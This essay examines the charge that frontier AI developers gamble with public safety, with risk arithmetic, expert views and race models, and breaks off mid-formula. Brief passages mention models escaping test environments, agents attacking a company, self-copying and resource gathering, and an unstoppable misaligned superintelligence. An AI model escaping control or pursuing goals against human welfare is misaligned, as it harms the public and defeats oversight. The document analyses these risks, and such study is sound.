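# The charge that AI companies are "rolling the dice" with frontier AI, and the replies

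## What the critics accuse AI companies of

Only a few companies, known as developers, train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now the AI division of SpaceX). Since 2023 a growing number of critics, including leading computer scientists and former employees of the companies, have accused the developers of rolling the dice by building and releasing systems whose behaviour they cannot foresee, at other people's risk. The accusation ranges in gravity from faulty consumer products to human extinction. On 12 November 2026 a group of nonprofits took it to court, asking a San Francisco judge to stop five developers from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

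### How developers make a frontier model

The core of a frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called parameters. At the outset the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. Training consists largely of one step, repeated. A computer runs a passage of text through the network, which outputs a probability for every possible next word. A formula measures how far that output was from the word that really came next, and each parameter then moves a tiny amount in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In symbols:

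θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the parameters, L is the error, ∇L is the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, and η is the size of the adjustment. Developers repeat the step over trillions of words. They then give the model tasks, such as fixing a computer program, score its attempts (usually with another AI as judge) and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

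Engineers choose the text, tasks and scoring used to train a model, but no one writes down the rules by which the finished model will act. What the model has learned is spread across its parameters, where no one can read it as a programmer reads code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls AI "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He likens studying it to neuroscience, since researchers can identify small mechanisms but can't describe how the whole works in terms they fully understand. He adds that OpenAI's largest training runs "are experiments" and that the results sometimes surprise the company's researchers.

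The surprises matter most for alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations it was not trained on. Developers can run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, but the model will later encounter situations unlike any in the tests. Pachocki concedes that the field has no satisfactory theory of how trained behaviour carries over to such situations. He writes that scoring a model's conduct during training works very well in the average case but can still fail in situations the training did not cover.

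A training run is an experiment on a network in a data centre. It becomes an experiment on people when the public or the company's own staff use the model, or when a system under test escapes its test environment. So Pachocki's description is good evidence that developers cannot foresee their results, but whether they are reckless depends on what they do between getting a result and exposing anyone to it.

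### The 2023 letter and the four claims in it

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, gave the charge the form it has kept. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It proposed that developers and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The letter has drawn 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed.

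Four claims run through the letter, and each calls for its own kind of evidence:

1. Developers do not know what their systems will do. In the letter's words, "not even their creators" can understand, predict or reliably control them.
2. The possible harm is very large, up to "loss of control of our civilization."
3. Developers go ahead without adequate safeguards, in an "out-of-control race."
4. The people at risk have not agreed to it. "Unelected tech leaders" decide for them.

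The charge of gambling holds only if all four elements are present. A chemist who mixes unknown compounds in a sealed laboratory doesn't know what will happen, but nobody calls that gambling with the neighbours' lives. A surgeon may expose a patient to a serious risk of death and do nothing wrong, because the patient has agreed and the alternative is worse.

AI companies hardly dispute the charge that they don't fully understand their own models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that none of them deny being unable to fully explain or predict what their models do. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, went further, saying that humans cannot program AI to behave in a certain way and that it often misbehaves severely (The Washington Times, 2026). According to Axios, the companies reply that people can trust a technology without fully understanding it. Medicine offers some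 support for this, since doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But those doctors were giving the same substance to similar bodies year after year, while each frontier model is in effect a new substance, so it is unclear how far experience with one model carries over to the next.

In its extreme form, the claim of very large harm rests on a short argument. Developers may be able to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all mental work. They may get there quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Unless the developers have solved alignment by then, such a system may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare, and people may be unable to stop it. Pachocki thinks agents that can break into all but the most secure computer systems can affect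 much of the world without a body, contrary to the objection that software without robots can do little. Each step is open to doubt, and people who accept the argument still differ widely in their catastrophe estimates, the probabilities they put on human extinction or a comparable disaster (often called p(doom)).

The critics say the companies' safeguards are inadequate. Developers filter requests, monitor use and protect their models against theft. Most also publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger protection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to end in disaster, reviewed five such policies in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. MIRI objects that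 companies claim to manage risk responsibly "without showing their work", and argues that if they think the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low, they should publish the numbers.

Much then depends on what counts as "adequate." The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." In a 2024 essay, William Saunders, who worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, ranked kinds of evidence for safety from mathematical proof, which he considers out of reach for AI, down to "vibes." Extensive testing that tries to show dangerous abilities and fails ranks in the middle. Patching a specific behaviour after a system has proved dangerous ranks near the bottom, because a developer who does not understand the fault cannot know how many similar ones remain. Two people could agree on everything a company has done and still disagree about whether its safeguards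 are adequate, because they require different kinds of evidence.

Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* makes the complaint about consent through an analogy. A neighbour runs chemistry experiments in a shared building and tells you they could kill everyone in it. The article argues that you would be justified in calling the police even if you suspected he was lying. It likens the neighbour to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in 2023 described the bad case for advanced AI as "lights out for all of us." One can make this complaint without believing the worst predictions, but only by taking the executives' warnings as more than salesmanship, which some critics of the industry refuse to do.

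It is less clear what agreement would look like. Societies settle risks such as car traffic by law, without asking each pedestrian to consent, and a developer can say that it breaks no law. Saunders asks for as broad and legitimate an authority as circumstances allow, with at least some decision-makers who have no money or power at stake. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute goes further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in".

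### The public as test subjects, humanity as the stake

People who say that AI companies are experimenting on the public may mean either of two things, and the difference is easy to lose.

Some critics mean the products already on sale. In its complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges a "careless introduction of ChatGPT" that helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide and left minors addicted. Another plaintiff, in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, objects to the "breakneck" pace at which the company develops and releases its systems. Harms from these products happen to particular people, so investigators can count them and courts can try to establish their causes. The developer can also withdraw or repair the product. Users have consented in a limited sense by signing up, though a child or a shooter's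 victim has not.

Other critics are referring to the attempt to build superintelligence. A failure there could harm everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot, and there may be no chance to learn from the first serious one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, that there is nothing to do statistics on because humanity has not disappeared before. He thinks people must reason about such scenarios anyway.

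Evidence about one version of the charge has little bearing on the other. Millions of uneventful chatbot conversations provide almost no evidence about a system that could outwit its makers, and proof that superintelligence is impossible would not clear OpenAI of the allegations in Florida. Some critics hold one version and reject the other. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse or redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. The writer Cal Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale, but he also says OpenAI was reckless to run its summer 2026 experiments, in which AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. He argues that belief in superintelligence itself causes harm, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the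 damage they do along the way.

Bengio considers the choice between addressing present harms and preventing extinction a false one, and many of the rules he proposes would help with both. The plaintiffs in the November 2026 suit also link the two, objecting in their complaint, as quoted by Swenson, to "unsafe products — much less ones that could kill us all." Linking them may be good advocacy, but a court or reader still has to weigh the two claims separately.

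### From dice to Russian roulette

The gambling language came in after the 2023 letter, and its best-known early example has become separated from its context. Bengio spoke of "playing dice with humanity's future" in the same interview with Lovely, in autumn 2023, and the remark was printed in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). He was responding to the views of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, who had suggested that AI might rightly succeed humanity. He applied the phrase to deliberately building AI that has its own interests and could overpower people, which he wanted to make a crime. The podcast episode's title extended the phrase to AI labs in general. In the same conversation, Bengio said the labs' own bet, that they can build machines both safe and very powerful, "might be reasonable" but needed care. He later became harsher,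 and by October 2025 he was warning that companies racing for dominance could bring extinction closer, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*.

Saunders applied the image to the companies in 2024, when he predicted that developers would face a series of high-risk decisions as their systems grew more capable, "each time rolling the dice" on whether the newest one had become truly dangerous. In this version of the charge, a developer takes the risk again with each new model. Releasing ten models without disaster does not show that the eleventh is safe, because the eleventh may be the first that is truly dangerous. In January 2025 Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, called the whole race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most things a human can) "a very risky gamble, with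 huge downside" (Fortune, 2025).

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, mainly blames governments. He has studied AI for more than 40 years and published one of its standard textbooks (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he accused governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting private entities "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (NDTV, 2026, *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher*). He believes that the chief executives would each like to disarm but that their investors would fire any who did so alone. On this view, the lack of a rule binding all the companies is more to blame than anyone's character.

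The phrase "gambling with our lives" comes from a post, quoted in Fortune (2026), by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. More than 100 million people saw the post within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, rightly cautions that this reach does not make the claim more credible than earlier warnings that few people read.

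All these images wrongly imply that the odds are known, as they are with dice and revolvers. They also leave out the possible benefits, which matter to the defence because developers say they are pursuing cures and prosperity that everyone would share.

### The replies

Defenders of the companies give five main answers. The first is iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps so that developers and society can learn from each before the next. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) describes OpenAI giving its video tool Sora to selected creators and testers first. The second is that safety frameworks and evaluations catch dangers in time. Anthropic has said that it acts to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension," a line quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. The third is that stopping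 alone would let less careful rivals take the lead, so a responsible developer adds little risk beyond what would exist without its models. Coxon attributes this reasoning to Anthropic, according to Chivers (2026) in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*. The fourth is that delay has drawbacks of its own. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against dangerous AI controlled by others, though he also favours deliberately slowing frontier development. The fifth is that the catastrophe is implausible. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

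These answers are not all consistent. People who cite gradual release and testing dispute the claim about safeguards. Those who cite rivals or delay mostly grant that the technology is dangerous but hold that going ahead is still safer. Ball denies the danger that gives their arguments much of their urgency. None of the five answers means that the people at risk have consented.

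## When is it acceptable to expose others to a risk of catastrophe?

Everyone imposes some risk on other people. The mathematician Olle Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster. A rule against all such risks would forbid nearly everything, so the dispute is about how much risk the benefits of AI can justify, and who may decide.

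*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares releasing a new frontier model to a taxi ride in which the driver reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström sees three differences between the driver and Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5. Nobody knows the probability of disaster in Altman's case, the stakes are vastly greater, and the taxi driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three call for more restraint from Altman. Of the three, the difference in stakes is the doubtful reason for restraint, because what matters is how the gain compares with the loss, and the possible benefits of AI are also vastly greater than five minutes saved.

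### The break-even risk

Suppose that building a powerful AI system brings a gain B if all goes well and a loss L if it ends in catastrophe, both measured against never building it. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of going ahead is

(1 − p)B − pL

This is greater than zero only if

p < B/(B + L)

The break-even risk is 50% when the gain and the loss are equal, and 1% when the loss is 99 times the gain. For the taxi passengers, the loss is many thousands of times the gain, so a 1% risk is far too high.

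Expected value is a contested guide when probabilities are tiny. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one technical product. But he does not treat the calculation as decisive, because multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses leads to conclusions that few people can follow in practice. This problem is less serious when the disputed risk is several percent.

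A more practical worry is that the estimates may be wrong. For this reason, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, would not let a developer go ahead if the benefits only narrowly exceeded the costs. He suggests that benefits ten times the costs might be enough, provided that independent reviewers check the case. If B and L are equal, a tenfold margin lowers the acceptable risk from 50% to about 9%.

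### When it pays to wait

The break-even formula compares building a system now with never building it. Often a developer could also build it later, when researchers know more about making it safe. Call the risk today p₀, the risk after a delay p₁, and the cost of the delay C, in the same units as B and L. Waiting is better if

(p₀ − p₁)(B + L) > C

The reduction in risk applies to both the gain (B) and the loss (L), because a safer launch makes the gain more likely and the loss less likely.

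Suppose B and L are both 100 and today's risk is 10%. Going ahead is then much better than never building, because the break-even risk is 50%. But if a two-year delay would halve the risk to 5%, the delay is worth 0.05 × 200 = 10, so it is the better choice unless the losses from waiting exceed 10. A developer can therefore be right that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks and still have no case for launching this year. By the same formula, a delay only brings losses if nobody uses it to make the system safer.

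### Repeated throws

Developers release new models every few months, and small risks add up. If each of 20 releases carried an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep the total at 1%, each release would have to carry a risk of about 0.05%.

Häggström makes this point with a figure from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed that each person state a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Aaronson gave his own as 2%, arguing that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might save it from some of them. That figure covered AI development as a whole. If every company applied it to every release, extinction would become more likely than survival after about 35 releases.

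This arithmetic assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. If 20 models rely on the same safety method, and it works either for all of them or for none, the total risk stays close to the risk of a single release. But a method that worked for weak models may fail for strong ones, which would make later releases more dangerous than earlier ones. Either way, a developer that justifies each release separately has not shown that the total risk of the series is acceptable.

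### What other industries accept

Regulators of dangerous industries often set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

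Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. Limits for accidents that kill many people at once vary more and are often much stricter. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that AI carries a 10% risk of killing everyone over a decade. That is about 1% a year, or roughly 10,000 times the limit of one in a million. The limit is meant for single deaths, and one for killing everyone would be stricter. Even if the true risk were a hundred times smaller, it would still be a hundred times the limit.

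Whether such limits transfer to AI is less clear. Koessler and her co-authors see several obstacles:

- There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail. Risk estimates therefore depend on models and expert judgement, which are less reliable than accident records.
- A company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate.
- Regulators usually set limits by looking at comparable activities. US nuclear regulators looked at coal power, and maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefit. AI may have no good comparison, and revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific advance.

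Koessler and colleagues conclude that limits on risk should help companies decide where to set their capability thresholds, but should not settle decisions alone until risk estimates improve. They see a use for such limits even now, because a company that names its limit in advance cannot so easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. In 2024 they found no developer with a clear limit of this kind. Developers still rely mostly on capability thresholds, or on how much risk a model adds to some baseline, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The thresholds can be vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which includes no number that a regulator could enforce.

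So the exact limits do not apply to frontier AI, but the lack of good estimates is a poor defence for a developer. Regulators would not let an aircraft carry passengers if its maker could not estimate the chance of a fatal failure. Häggström likewise thinks developers should bear the burden of showing, before release, that the risk is small.

The nearest precedent for a risk to everyone is the first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945, for which no one set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely. Häggström stresses that their report ends by calling further work "highly desirable", and concludes that the project went ahead without being sure. However, the report is dated 1946, a year after the test, so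 it is imperfect evidence of what the physicists believed when the test took place. Saunders believes that the calculations had settled the matter beyond reasonable doubt and says he could have accepted the test on that basis. He would have opposed it if the evidence had been much weaker, and he thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom was probably too high.

On either account, the physicists had a theory from which they could calculate the danger. AI developers have no comparable theory. Häggström notes that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in the technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources, and that the risks needed further research. Neither the bomb test nor GPT-4's release caused a catastrophe, but a good outcome doesn't show that the decision was sound.

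### Experiments on society

If nobody can estimate the probabilities, one alternative is to judge how a developer runs the experiment. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel of Delft University of Technology has developed rules for doing so. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to assess its benefits and risks. Such a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what it will do to society, but by the time its effects are clear, society may depend on it too much to change it. He proposes introducing it gradually, watching what happens and adjusting.

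In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) lists 16 conditions for acceptably introducing an experimental technology into society, derived from the ethics of medical experiments. Those who introduce the technology should first learn what they can by other reasonable means, such as laboratory tests. They should contain the risks as far as reasonably possible, scale up slowly, monitor the results, and be able and willing to stop. It must be reasonable to expect some benefit to society, and it must be clear who is responsible for what. The people affected should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. Vulnerable people need extra protection, benefits and hazards should be fairly shared, and any harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated. He deliberately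 does not require proof that the benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to provide it.

These conditions support iterative deployment, at least for chatbots, which a company can monitor, repair or withdraw. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, adds that some knowledge about language models can only come from real use, since laboratory tests target known abilities and do not reproduce the settings where people use the models. But he also finds that ethical oversight of this research is missing or imperfect. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts this with medicine, where codes written since 1947 govern experiments on human subjects.

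An attempt to build superintelligence looks much worse when judged by the same conditions. Nobody could withdraw from the experiment, and extinction can't be reversed or compensated for. But van de Poel might not apply his framework this way. He warns that dramatic but very unlikely scenarios, such as tiny robots copying themselves until they have consumed the planet, draw attention away from more important problems. Mollen suggests that worries about superintelligence may belong in the same category. This argument helps the companies only if a catastrophe from superintelligence is very unlikely, which is the point in dispute.

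### Precaution, and what it forbids

Another response to unknown probabilities is the precautionary principle. A well-known version, in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This leaves open how much governments should do. A stronger version forbids any activity that might cause a catastrophe until its backers show that it is safe. The 2023 open letter's demand that systems be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" is close to this stronger version.

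The strong version of the principle can't guide the choice between developing advanced AI and delaying it, because it forbids both. If advanced AI could cure fatal diseases or help stop a pandemic, delaying it might also do irreversible harm, and nobody can show that delay is safe.

Defenders of precaution can answer that wrongly going ahead is worse than wrongly waiting. Saunders says he fears the consequences of acting more than those of not acting, and thinks this is the right attitude when a failure would be unrecoverable. If humanity waits needlessly, it can still build the system later, but it can't recover from extinction. This is a good reason to lean towards waiting, but it applies to humanity as a whole, since someone who dies of cancer during the delay can't benefit from a system built later.

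### The case for taking the risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models how much danger greater prosperity could justify. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. He says he made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

To compare money with survival, he uses the value that Americans place on a year of life, about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for one more year then brings a gain of 10% of consumption and an expected loss of 1% × 6 = 6%, so it is worth doing. As people grow richer, though, another year of life becomes worth more to them relative to another dollar. They should stop when

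v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. With these figures, g/δ is 10, so they should stop when v(c) has risen from 6 to 10.

When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. In that case, Jones finds it best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but carries a one in three chance that they don't. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and it is best to stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2%, the expected loss of 12% exceeds the gain of 10%, and it is best never to start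 running the AI, even if γ is 1.

In a second version of the model, society takes the whole risk at once, and AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
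|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, which Jones finds more plausible than a value of 1 or less, even limitless wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer life justifies a much larger one, because people are then accepting one risk of death to reduce another. The case for haste therefore depends much more on medical advances than on economic growth.

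Jones acknowledges that he treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people would consider extinction worse. He also acknowledges leaving out the possibility of lowering the risk by waiting, so his cut-offs apply to a choice between now and never.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the risk of extinction from AI, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that "the baseline is not safe." He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The operation may kill the patient, who will certainly die without it. Some 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease.

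His simplest calculation compares years of life. Without superintelligence, people alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. If medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching at once therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%. This is the break-even formula again, with B = 1,360 and L = 40. The startling result comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. Bostrom also concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and allowing for this makes the best policy somewhat more cautious.

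He does not conclude that anyone should launch at a risk of 97% if waiting would help. In his basic model of timing, safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. Rearranging his equation gives the level of risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is how fast the risk falls. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and a risk that falls by 10% a year, p* is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, people should wait about nine years. If it starts at 20%, they should wait eight months, and if it starts at 5%, they should launch at once.

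But the death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, is too high for short delays. The current 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With that lower rate, p* drops to about 6%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% is closer to ten years than to eight months. This correction is rough because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but it shows that Bostrom's simplest model overstates the harm of a short delay.

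Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for instance by pushing developers to work in secret or by becoming a permanent ban. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

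### Future generations and consent

Bostrom's calculation covers only people alive now. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned a second analysis focused on reducing extinction risk, but set it aside for future work that "might never get done". Counting future people could change the answer completely, because extinction would then mean losing far more than the remaining years of those now living, while a decade's delay would take very little from humanity's long future. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

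Jones finds that giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. The acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can rise above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because future generations would live longer too. The second result assumes that people can't get these longer lives without taking the risk. If the same medicine could be developed later and more safely, future generations would have good reason to prefer waiting.

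Häggström thinks there is no need to bring in future people, since the people now alive have enough at stake. In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he objects mainly that Bostrom "says not a word" about consent and assumes that people want only long and pleasant lives. He guesses that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this guess, and Bostrom doesn't ask people either.

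The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a heart patient decides only about his own life. Bostrom's own analysis shows that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch, while the young and healthy do better with a later one. No single date suits everyone, so whoever chooses the date takes risks with some people's lives for the benefit of others.

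Developers are also not typical of the people they would be choosing for. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones remarks that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but also that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept larger ones.

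People who favor developing AI quickly can reply that those who are dying now have not consented to a delay. That is true, and it should trouble anyone who wants a long delay. But withholding a possible cure is different from imposing a new danger, and even people who might be cured may refuse the risk, just as a dying patient may refuse an operation.

Häggström and van de Poel both accept that consent can't require everyone on Earth to agree, because one refusal could then stop any large project. Van de Poel asks for approval by democratic bodies, with safeguards against a majority sacrificing a minority for its own benefit. Häggström wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population, after elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. His standard fits the size of the danger better, since a catastrophe would not stop at the borders of the country that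 approved the project, but no existing institution could apply it. A national legislature could at least limit the risk developers may impose on its citizens and require developers to show that they are below the limit.

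## Would stopping alone make things worse?

Without a law that limits every developer, a company that decides its own work is too dangerous can restrain only itself. Developers often reply that stopping alone would make things worse, because less careful rivals would then lead development.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, the textbook case of a collective action problem. Suppose two developers can each race or slow down. If one expects the other to race, slowing down would lose it customers and investors while doing little for safety. If it expects the other to slow down, racing would win it the market. So both race, even though they would rather both slow down, because they would then keep their relative positions and face less danger.

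The comparison may be too bleak. A developer that seriously fears extinction might rather slow down together with its rivals than win alone, since the winner would die with everyone else. Two such developers would race only because neither trusts the other to slow down, so a reliable way to check on each other might be enough to stop them. Developers who mainly want profit would also need penalties.

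### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s, using the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

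A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. In the simplest case, there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth se to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. Teams therefore stop cutting safety when

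se/µ = 1/n

which gives s = µ/(en), or total safety if that number is above 1.

The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, for a race in which µ is 1. At that value, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
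|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do. A low µ, which means that a team gains more by taking risks than by being skilful, also increases the danger. Surprisingly, knowing who is ahead makes the race more dangerous too. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Frontier developers publish test scores with most releases, so they are probably closer to the last column than to the first.

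The percentages are not based on data, and the model leaves out governments, repeated releases and the choice to drop out. It does show that a race can become reckless even if every team would prefer safety. This only partly helps a company defend its part in the race, because in the model all teams choose their precautions in the same way and one more competitor usually adds to the danger. A developer that says its participation makes the world safer therefore has to claim that it differs from its rivals.

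### When a careful developer lowers the risk

Let b be the risk of catastrophe if a typical rival leads, and a the lower risk if the careful developer does. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is b. If it takes part, it has a probability w of leading, but its presence also speeds up the race and adds a risk h. The total is then

wa + (1 − w)b + h

This is less than b only if

w(b − a) > h

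Suppose, for illustration, that the careful developer has a 30% chance of leading, and that the risk is 10% if it leads and 20% if a rival does. Then w(b − a) is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, or three percentage points. If the developer's presence adds two points of risk, taking part lowers the total from 20% to 19%. If its presence adds five points, taking part raises the total to 22%. The developer is equally careful in both cases, so its good intentions can't show whether taking part lowers the risk.

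Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the company estimating them profits from a favourable estimate. The difference between b and a is especially doubtful for superintelligence. If no developer knows how to align such a system, even the most careful one would be only slightly safer than the rest.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which amounts to admitting that h is above zero. But he argues that Anthropic also makes its rivals safer, in what he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies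 then become much more interested in those practices.

This adds a benefit that the simple condition leaves out. If the careful developer's example lowers the risk from its rivals by d, taking part reduces total risk when

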